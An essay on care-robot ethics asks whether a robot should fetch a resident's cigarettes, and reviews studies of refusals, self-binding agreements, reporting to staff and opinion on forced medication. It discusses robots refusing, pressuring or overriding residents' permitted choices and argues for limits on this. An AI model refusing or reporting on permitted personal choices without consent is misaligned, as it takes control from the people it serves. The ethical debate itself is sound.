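Studies of chatbots suggest that people respond better to a refusal that includes an explanation or a useful next step. In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024), Wester and colleagues compared four styles of refusal. Participants found a brief refusal without a reason the most frustrating and least useful, and generally liked one that redirected them to something the chatbot could do. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge chatbot replies. Partial help, such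 as general information without the details needed to act on it, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A care robot could similarly say, "I can't carry these into the day room, but I can bring them to the garden door."

These studies measured people's opinions of refusals, and people may approve of a refusal they should have objected to. A charming robot could keep a resident from his own belongings for months without a complaint. When a robot refuses, it should at least make clear that it is refusing, give its real reason, and tell the resident who could help him instead.

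### When the resident asks the robot to refuse him later

Suppose the resident who wants to stop smoking tells the robot on Monday, "If I ask for my cigarettes this week, don't bring them." On Wednesday he asks for them.

A robot that keeps to such an agreement need not be paternalistic, because the resident has consented to it and the robot isn't substituting its judgement for his. He judged on Monday that he would ask for cigarettes and regret it, and he chose the robot to prevent that. The smokers who deposited money they would lose if they didn't quit did much the same. A robot that refused to make any such agreement would leave him with less control over his life.

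Many people want arrangements of this kind for much more serious matters. Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked people in the UK with bipolar disorder about self-binding directives, in which someone asks in advance to be treated when they are ill, even if they refuse at the time. Of the 565 who explained their views, 82% were in favour. Most said they knew from experience how their decisions changed during an episode. A smoker who has tried to quit six times also knows how his decisions change during a craving, although a craving rarely changes a person's judgement as much as mania does.

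It is hard to say why Monday's wish should have authority over Wednesday's. Thomas Schelling discussed the problem in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1983). If I promise you something, you can hold me to it or release me. A man who makes a promise to himself can therefore release himself whenever he likes, so the promise hardly binds him. A robot doesn't change this much, because it loses nothing if he smokes and so has no claim of its own to insist on. Its only reason to refuse him on Wednesday is that he wanted it to on Monday.

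The resident must be able to revoke the agreement. Otherwise the robot would go on enforcing a wish he no longer had, and he would lose a freedom he can use without harming anyone else. But an agreement he can revoke instantly is useless, since he will cancel it as soon as he wants a cigarette. A compromise is to make cancellation take effect after a delay that he chooses in advance. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme is stricter. It lets gamblers block themselves from gambling websites for at least six months, with no way to cancel early, and when the period ends they have to ask for access and wait another 24 hours.

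A six-month delay seems far too long for a resident who depends on the robot for his belongings. A few minutes would outlast many single cravings, but another may follow within the hour, and withdrawal usually lasts two to four weeks. A day is a reasonable place to start, as the example of George and Walter suggests. Suppose the robot brings a cigarette only if the resident ordered it the day before. George decides today against smoking tomorrow, so he doesn't order a cigarette, but Walter does. The robot then brings one only to Walter, without having to judge either man. But George might still place an order during a craving, and Walter would have good reason to resent the rule if he had never agreed to it.

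Cancelling the whole agreement is a bigger step than making one exception, so the robot needs to tell a change of mind from a craving. It can consider when he asks to cancel and whether he keeps asking. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that he has really changed his mind. During a craving, he would ask to cancel with probability 0.95 if he has changed his mind and 0.9 if he hasn't, so his request raises the chance only to 0.21. Now suppose the robot asks him on a calm morning, when he would confirm the cancellation with probability 0.9 if he has changed his mind and 0.15 if he hasn't. One confirmation raises the original 0.2 to 0.6, and a second on another morning raises it to 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the second increase would be smaller if he might say yes again merely to be consistent, but confirmations on two calm mornings are clearly better evidence than repeated requests during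 a craving.

His reasons may also help. "The doctor says I have three months left" is new information, and most people would see why it matters. "Just this one" is what he warned the robot he would say. But he shouldn't have to give a good reason. If he confirms on both mornings, the agreement is over even if he gives no reason, and a robot that kept refusing him would be paternalistic.

He should make the agreement when he is calm and his daughter is out of the room, since a promise made to please her isn't quite his own. It should cover what the robot will do, for how long, and how he can end it. It should bind only the robot. If he can walk to his bag or ask a nurse for it, Monday's decision takes away only one easy way of getting cigarettes. If he can't leave his chair, the robot should pass his request to a person when he insists, so the two of them can talk about it.

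One objection is that patients can withdraw consent to medical treatment at any moment, so a smoker shouldn't have to wait a day. But treatment does something to a person's body, while the robot only declines to carry something. This answer works only if he has another way to get his cigarettes. Otherwise the agreement would confine him, and even a day might be too long.

### Telling staff

In Anderson and Anderson's scenario, EthEl tells a resident why it can't accept another postponement, and only then goes to the nurse. This is a good practice to copy, because a resident who knows that the robot is about to report him can change his mind, correct a mistake or speak to the nurse himself.

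Telling staff can affect the resident for longer than refusing, though it seems milder because nobody has yet stopped him from doing anything. The effects of a refusal may be over within hours, but he can't take back a report to staff. A note that he asked for cigarettes may stay in his file, reach his daughter and affect how every carer treats him. He may also stop being honest with the robot about what he wants from his bag.

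The makers of ElliQ discussed what they called the AI's loyalty, in particular whether a relative who pays for the robot should have a claim on what it records. They decided that the user should control the data. Berlinger and colleagues report that the code allows ElliQ to share information only with the user's explicit and specific permission, and requires the company to make sure he understands what he is agreeing to. The robot is also meant to detect who is in the room, so that it doesn't mention his medication in front of a guest. It shouldn't mention his cigarettes in front of a guest either.

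The resident who wants to stop smoking would benefit from giving the robot permission to share specific information. He might let it tell one nurse, but not his daughter, whenever he asks for a cigarette, so that the nurse can come and sit with him. He should be able to withdraw that permission at once. A delay can protect his resolution to quit, but he seems to gain nothing from waiting to get his privacy back.

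Jenkins and Draper warn that helping older people may not be the same as helping their carers, and that a robot can worsen existing tensions between them. If a robot sends a daughter a weekly count of her father's cigarettes, she has something new to argue with him about. The count may reassure her, but it helps her while making things worse for him.

The robot sometimes has to tell someone without the resident's permission. It should call someone immediately if he is about to light a cigarette beside an oxygen supply, and it should tell a nurse if he says he hopes the cigarettes will kill him. If a resident may lack capacity, someone has to hear about the request before anyone can decide what to do. In each case the robot can share only what the other person needs to know. It can tell the nurse that there is a lighter near the oxygen in room 12 without listing everything the resident has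 asked for since March.

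## What older people, carers and the public think the robot should do

Researchers have asked older people, carers and the general public about cases somewhat like Mohammed's. The cases involve leg exercises, online poker, alcohol, junk food and unwanted medicine, so how far the answers apply to cigarettes depends on what each study asked.

### Focus groups in three countries

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Each group consisted of older people, informal carers such as relatives, or paid carers. All the groups discussed invented stories about people who live alone with the ACCOMPANY project's robot. Draper and Sorell wanted to see whether participants shared their view that autonomy should normally come first.

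In one story, Maria is 78 and has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved about. The robot suggests several times a day that she walk to the window, but she ignores it because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. She also has it bring her drinks, though the nurse would like her to walk to the kitchen and have the robot carry them back. When the nurse asks, Maria says she is moving more.

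Louis is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he once lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law took turns staying with him and discovered that he plays online poker through the robot and often loses. They want to block the poker site and have the robot alert them whenever he falls. Louis says what he does with his money is up to him, and he doesn't want them rushing round after every fall.

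Older participants mostly looked for a compromise, and tended to think the person's wishes should prevail if they couldn't find one. Informal carers relied on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers talked about negotiating and were less willing to make concessions. One paid carer would have told Louis that the alerts were "the bare minimum" if he wanted support at home. Paid carers also pointed out that they have to divide their time fairly between clients, so one client's choice can affect another's care.

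Persuasion did not always mean giving reasons. In another story, Frank's daughter wants him to join an online fishing forum, and one participant suggested showing it to him by pretending to press the wrong button. Many participants doubted that a robot could persuade or negotiate at all. There is less reason for that doubt now that robots such as ElliQ run on large language models, but better conversation doesn't address another objection many participants had, that robots should not replace people.

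Participants often judged the robot by the role they gave it. If they saw it as a servant, they expected it to do as it was told. If they saw it as a health worker, they thought it shouldn't help Louis gamble, because a nurse wouldn't suggest a game of poker. This comparison is less helpful for Mohammed, because a nurse wouldn't suggest a cigarette but might well hand a patient his own bag.

Some participants settled the conflicts by imagining that Maria or Louis had agreed to the robot's behaviour before it arrived. "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," said one in the Netherlands. The stories include no such agreement, and participants differed on how freely it would be made. One older participant assumed that nobody had threatened Maria with a care home if she refused the robot. An informal carer wanted people to sign an agreement to have the robot instead of going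 into a care home. Someone who signs to avoid a care home has consented, but the signature is weak evidence that they want the robot to overrule them.

Participants accepted some pressure from the robot, as long as it stopped before wearing the person down. They worried that Maria would become dehydrated if the robot tried to win a battle of wills over her drinks. But many also thought the authority paying for the robot could reasonably take it away from someone who wouldn't cooperate with its health functions. That threat would put heavy pressure on a man who needs the robot to reach his belongings, even if the robot never insisted on anything.

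The focus groups' views on health advice are the most relevant to Mohammed's case. Reminders to take medicine caused little controversy, but using the robot to prevent smoking, drinking, inactivity or a poor diet caused more. Participants doubted that a robot should limit older people's freedom to take risks with their own health. However, none of the stories includes a cigarette, so these are general opinions about smoking, not answers to a particular request.

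Participants made an exception for serious falls. In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should call for help if Louis could not get up, even if he had told it not to. They would let him choose whom it called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited. Some participants would also let his family remove poker from the robot, because he could still gamble in other ways. By the same reasoning, they might let a robot refuse cigarettes to a man who can get them from his bag himself, but not to one who can't leave his chair.

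Draper and Sorell wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between values they had already chosen, and they acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. They did not count how many people held each view or try to generalise from their participants, so the responses show which considerations people find relevant, but not how common each opinion is among older people or carers.

### A poll about a drink and junk food

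Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses to a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank. The poll asked about two people whose doctors had advised them to change their habits. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, tells her care robot to bring her a drink. Jack, who is 42, severely obese and unable to use his right side after a stroke, asks his robot for junk food.

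In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should comply at least sometimes if the patient owned it, compared with fewer than half if someone else owned it. "At least sometimes" includes respondents who thought the robot should comply only occasionally, so this does not mean that three quarters would have it bring any particular drink.

When the poll asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, respondents split evenly. This may be consistent with their other answers. The drop from over three quarters to under half means that more than a quarter of respondents changed their answer to "never" when the owner changed, and all of them could belong to the half who thought ownership should matter.

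Respondents may also have inferred the robot's purpose from who owned it. If Emma bought it, she presumably wanted help around the house, whereas a hospital might have sent it as part of her treatment. The poll can't distinguish this inference from a belief in property rights. A follow-up could describe a hospital that lends Emma a robot and promises it will do what she asks. If most people then wanted it to bring the drink, what she was promised would matter more to them than who paid for the robot.

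Some respondents proposed compromises. One wanted the robot to refuse once or twice and then obey, which is similar to the focus groups' view that pressure must end. Another suggested that the patient and doctor program the robot together.

The respondents chose to take part in a poll about robot ethics, so they don't represent the public, let alone people who need care. The poll is also more than a decade old. It is still valuable because, unlike most of the research here, it covers what a robot should do when someone asks for something harmful that they can't fetch themselves.

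### Experiments on forced medication

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) first interviewed 30 residents, with an average age of 80, in nine Finnish residential homes. The residents heard a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient. Their most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness. Many focused so much on the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

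The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would have been better. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would understand what she was doing. Many others said that a patient could ask a human nurse for her reasons, and that she could check the order with the doctor. This helps explain why a robot's refusal might upset Mohammed even if he would accept the same decision from a nurse. A robot that gave its real reason and could call someone who could change the decision would address part of the objection.

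The paper reports a total of 2,150 participants across the four experiments that followed. Participants read about a patient in 2035 who refuses medicine. A doctor has told a nurse, either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it, but the nurse's own information suggests that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse then either forces the patient to take it or respects the refusal. Participants rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, each from 1 to 7.

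The table gives the number of people in each analysis. B is the estimated gap between the ratings of the human and the robot when they used force. Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, leaving out the variation explained by the other factors.

| Where | People | What else varied | B | Partial η², using force | Partial η², extra effect if the nurse is a robot |
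|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Online | 981 | The nurse's competence | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Library in Helsinki | 267 | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was human or an AI | 1.44 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

People disapproved of force more when a robot nurse used it than when a human nurse did. This difference appeared in every experiment but was modest, accounting for 2% to 6% of the variation in ratings. When the nurse respected the patient's refusal, people generally rated human and robot nurses about equally.

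Participants did not always favour the patient's choice. When the story described a human nurse as incompetent, they rated her slightly higher for following the doctor's order than for respecting the patient's refusal (B = 0.35). They rated a competent human nurse higher for respecting the refusal. The robot's ratings did not reverse in this way, so participants did not simply treat it as an incompetent nurse.

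The experiments can't show whether people liked the robot for respecting the patient or for disobeying the doctor, because in the stories it always did both. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge both interpretations. The difference would matter if a nurse told a robot not to bring Mohammed his cigarettes, because fetching them would respect his choice but disobey her, as in the experiments. If nobody had given the robot an order, bringing them when he asked would respect his choice without disobeying anyone.

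### Insisting without using force

Researchers in Portugal later removed the use of force from the story and presented it to 524 adults, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. In their version, a human or robot nurse explains the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of not taking it, then either respects the patient's decision or tells her she will have to take it. On a seven-point scale of moral acceptance, respecting her decision averaged 5.16 and insisting 4.54. Whether the nurse was a human or a robot made no significant difference.

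People may therefore object more to physical force when it comes from a robot than from a human, but not object more to insistence. This comparison is tentative because the two sets of studies involved people in different countries and used different wording. A spoken refusal to fetch Mohammed's bag is more like insistence than force, so the Finnish experiments are not good evidence that people would object to it more because it came from a robot.

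The Portuguese researchers also found that the nurse who respected the patient's choice seemed much warmer (partial η² = 0.25) but slightly less competent (0.016) and slightly less trustworthy (0.013). Even with differences this small, a care home that chose whichever robot seemed most competent might end up with one that overrules its residents.

The participants came from social networks and the researchers' acquaintances, and their average age was 39. The researchers excluded more than a third of the people who started, mostly for leaving too many questions unanswered.

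### What staff, relatives and residents expect

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (September 2025) studies a robot that takes residents to therapy, using interviews and two focus groups at a nursing home. The 23 participants were eight caregivers, five therapists, five residents, three relatives and two bystanders. All the groups would ultimately let a resident refuse therapy, but all except the residents wanted some persuasion first.

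One therapist said that she and her colleagues always try to motivate a resident at least twice. She thought a person can sense when someone is still undecided and when further talk is pointless, but doubted that a robot could. Care staff and therapists also wanted the robot to notify them when a resident refused, so that they could step in. A resident who refused the robot might therefore simply be asked again by a member of staff.

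Five residents are too few to show what most residents want, and they may have been reluctant to criticise staff because a member of the care staff sat in on their focus group. Even so, a designer who consulted only professionals and families could easily build in pressure that residents hadn't asked for.

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, questioned 298 people with healthcare experience in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, lift patients into bed, measure vital signs or help people walk. They liked all four, with average overall ratings from 5.46 to 6.59 out of 7 and small differences between the robots.

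Participants often called for human oversight in their comments, and Londoño and colleagues report that participants wanted caregivers to be responsible for decisions about patients' health. That makes sense for a robot that lifts a frail patient. But if caregivers also decided whether Mohammed may smoke in the garden, he could object that he never gave them that decision. Participants weren't asked about a patient who wants something risky, so their approval of a robot that delivers supplies isn't evidence about whether it should deliver his cigarettes.

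### Robots that refuse dangerous orders

A newer experiment seems to support refusal. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, showed 54 people ten short stories in which someone asks a robot to do something clearly risky. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot obeys, refuses with concern for people's safety, or refuses and proposes a safer way to do the job. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it expressed concern and 6.20 when it proposed an alternative.

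These results fit the earlier ones once we consider who might get hurt. An overloaded crate can fall on a bystander, and a trolley would serve the supervisor just as well as an unsafe lift. Mohammed, by contrast, may be the only person at risk if he smokes in the garden, and he may want the cigarette itself. The experiment is therefore closer to a request for a lighter near an oxygen supply, where other people could also be hurt.

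None of the stories included a blunt refusal, so the ratings can't separate how much people valued the refusal itself from how much they valued the sympathy or the alternative. The participants were also young, averaging 22, and most lived in Ukraine. Kuzmenko and Shvai want to repeat the work with more varied groups.

### How close these cases come to a cigarette

In some of these cases, the robot can respect the person's choice by leaving them alone, but in others it has to help them do something that may harm them.

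| Case | What respecting the choice requires | What people tended to want | Main difference from smoking in the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced medicine | Leaving the patient alone | Respect for the refusal | Refusing a cigarette does nothing to Mohammed's body |
| Therapy session | Accepting a refusal | Respect for the refusal, in most groups after some persuasion | He is asking for something, not turning it down |
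| Louis's poker | Giving him access to the site | Freedom to play, perhaps with limits on his stakes | Poker costs money and doesn't damage his lungs |
| Emma's drink | Fetching it | Depended on who owned the robot | Alcohol can impair her judgement within the hour |
| Jack's junk food | Fetching it | Depended on who owned the robot | Food produces no smoke and needs no lighter |
| Overloaded crate | Lifting it | Refusal with concern or an alternative | Other people may get hurt |

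Opinion is clearest when the robot can respect a choice by doing nothing. When it has to fetch a drink or junk food, opinion depends on other facts, such as who owns the robot. The studies of forced medication therefore strongly support a rule that a robot must never take a cigarette out of Mohammed's hand, but give much weaker support to the claim that it must fetch him one.

None of the studies tested whether people's views depend on the resident already owning the cigarettes. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that Emma already owns the bottle and others that the robot would have to buy it.

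Emma's drink and Jack's junk food are the closest comparisons to a cigarette, because Emma and Jack both depend on the robot to get something that may harm them slowly. But respondents weren't told what Emma thinks of her drinking. She might have decided to carry on, or she might have promised her daughter she would stop. Someone who answered "never" may have imagined an Emma who was struggling to stop, while someone who answered "always" may have imagined one who had decided to keep drinking. If so, they might agree if they were both picturing the same Emma.

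A better survey would describe Mohammed's request for each of the four kinds of resident, varying only his view of smoking, whether he has capacity, and whether he can reach the bag himself. If most people wanted the robot to fetch cigarettes for the settled smoker but withhold them from the man who had asked for help to quit, designers would know that a single rule for all smokers would seem wrong to those people.

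### What opinions can settle

Surveys and interviews are the right way to find out how people expect to react to a robot. They can show that residents dislike being nagged, or that staff would switch the robot off if it didn't report refusals. They can also correct designers' assumption that everyone in a care home shares the staff's priorities.

Of the studies here, only the Finnish interviews and the September 2025 study set out to question people living in care homes, and they questioned 35 residents in total. People who don't need care are a poor substitute for residents. In another experiment with invented scenarios, people who didn't need care valued robots' care far below human care, while people who already relied on care were equally comfortable with either.

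Some of the Finnish residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly to the story of forced medication and "supposed they would get used to anything". They may have minded less, or they may have lowered their expectations, as Sen argued people do when they have little control over their lives. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that residents who seem resigned to something approve of it.

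Participants in these studies judged stories, videos and demonstrations, and had not spent months with a robot that refused their requests. Someone who approves of a polite refusal in a story may feel differently when a robot refuses his own request for the fourth time that week. Others may hardly mind. A trial of several weeks, in which residents could overrule the robot or send it away at any time, would give much better evidence of how people react.

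Even a perfect survey couldn't show whether refusing Mohammed a cigarette is justified, because the respondents don't know how much it matters to him and would lose nothing by being wrong. If nine in ten would refuse him for the sake of his lungs, the refusal would be popular, and a manager might find it easier to defend. His neighbours' opinions matter more when he wants to smoke in the day room, because they would have to breathe the smoke.
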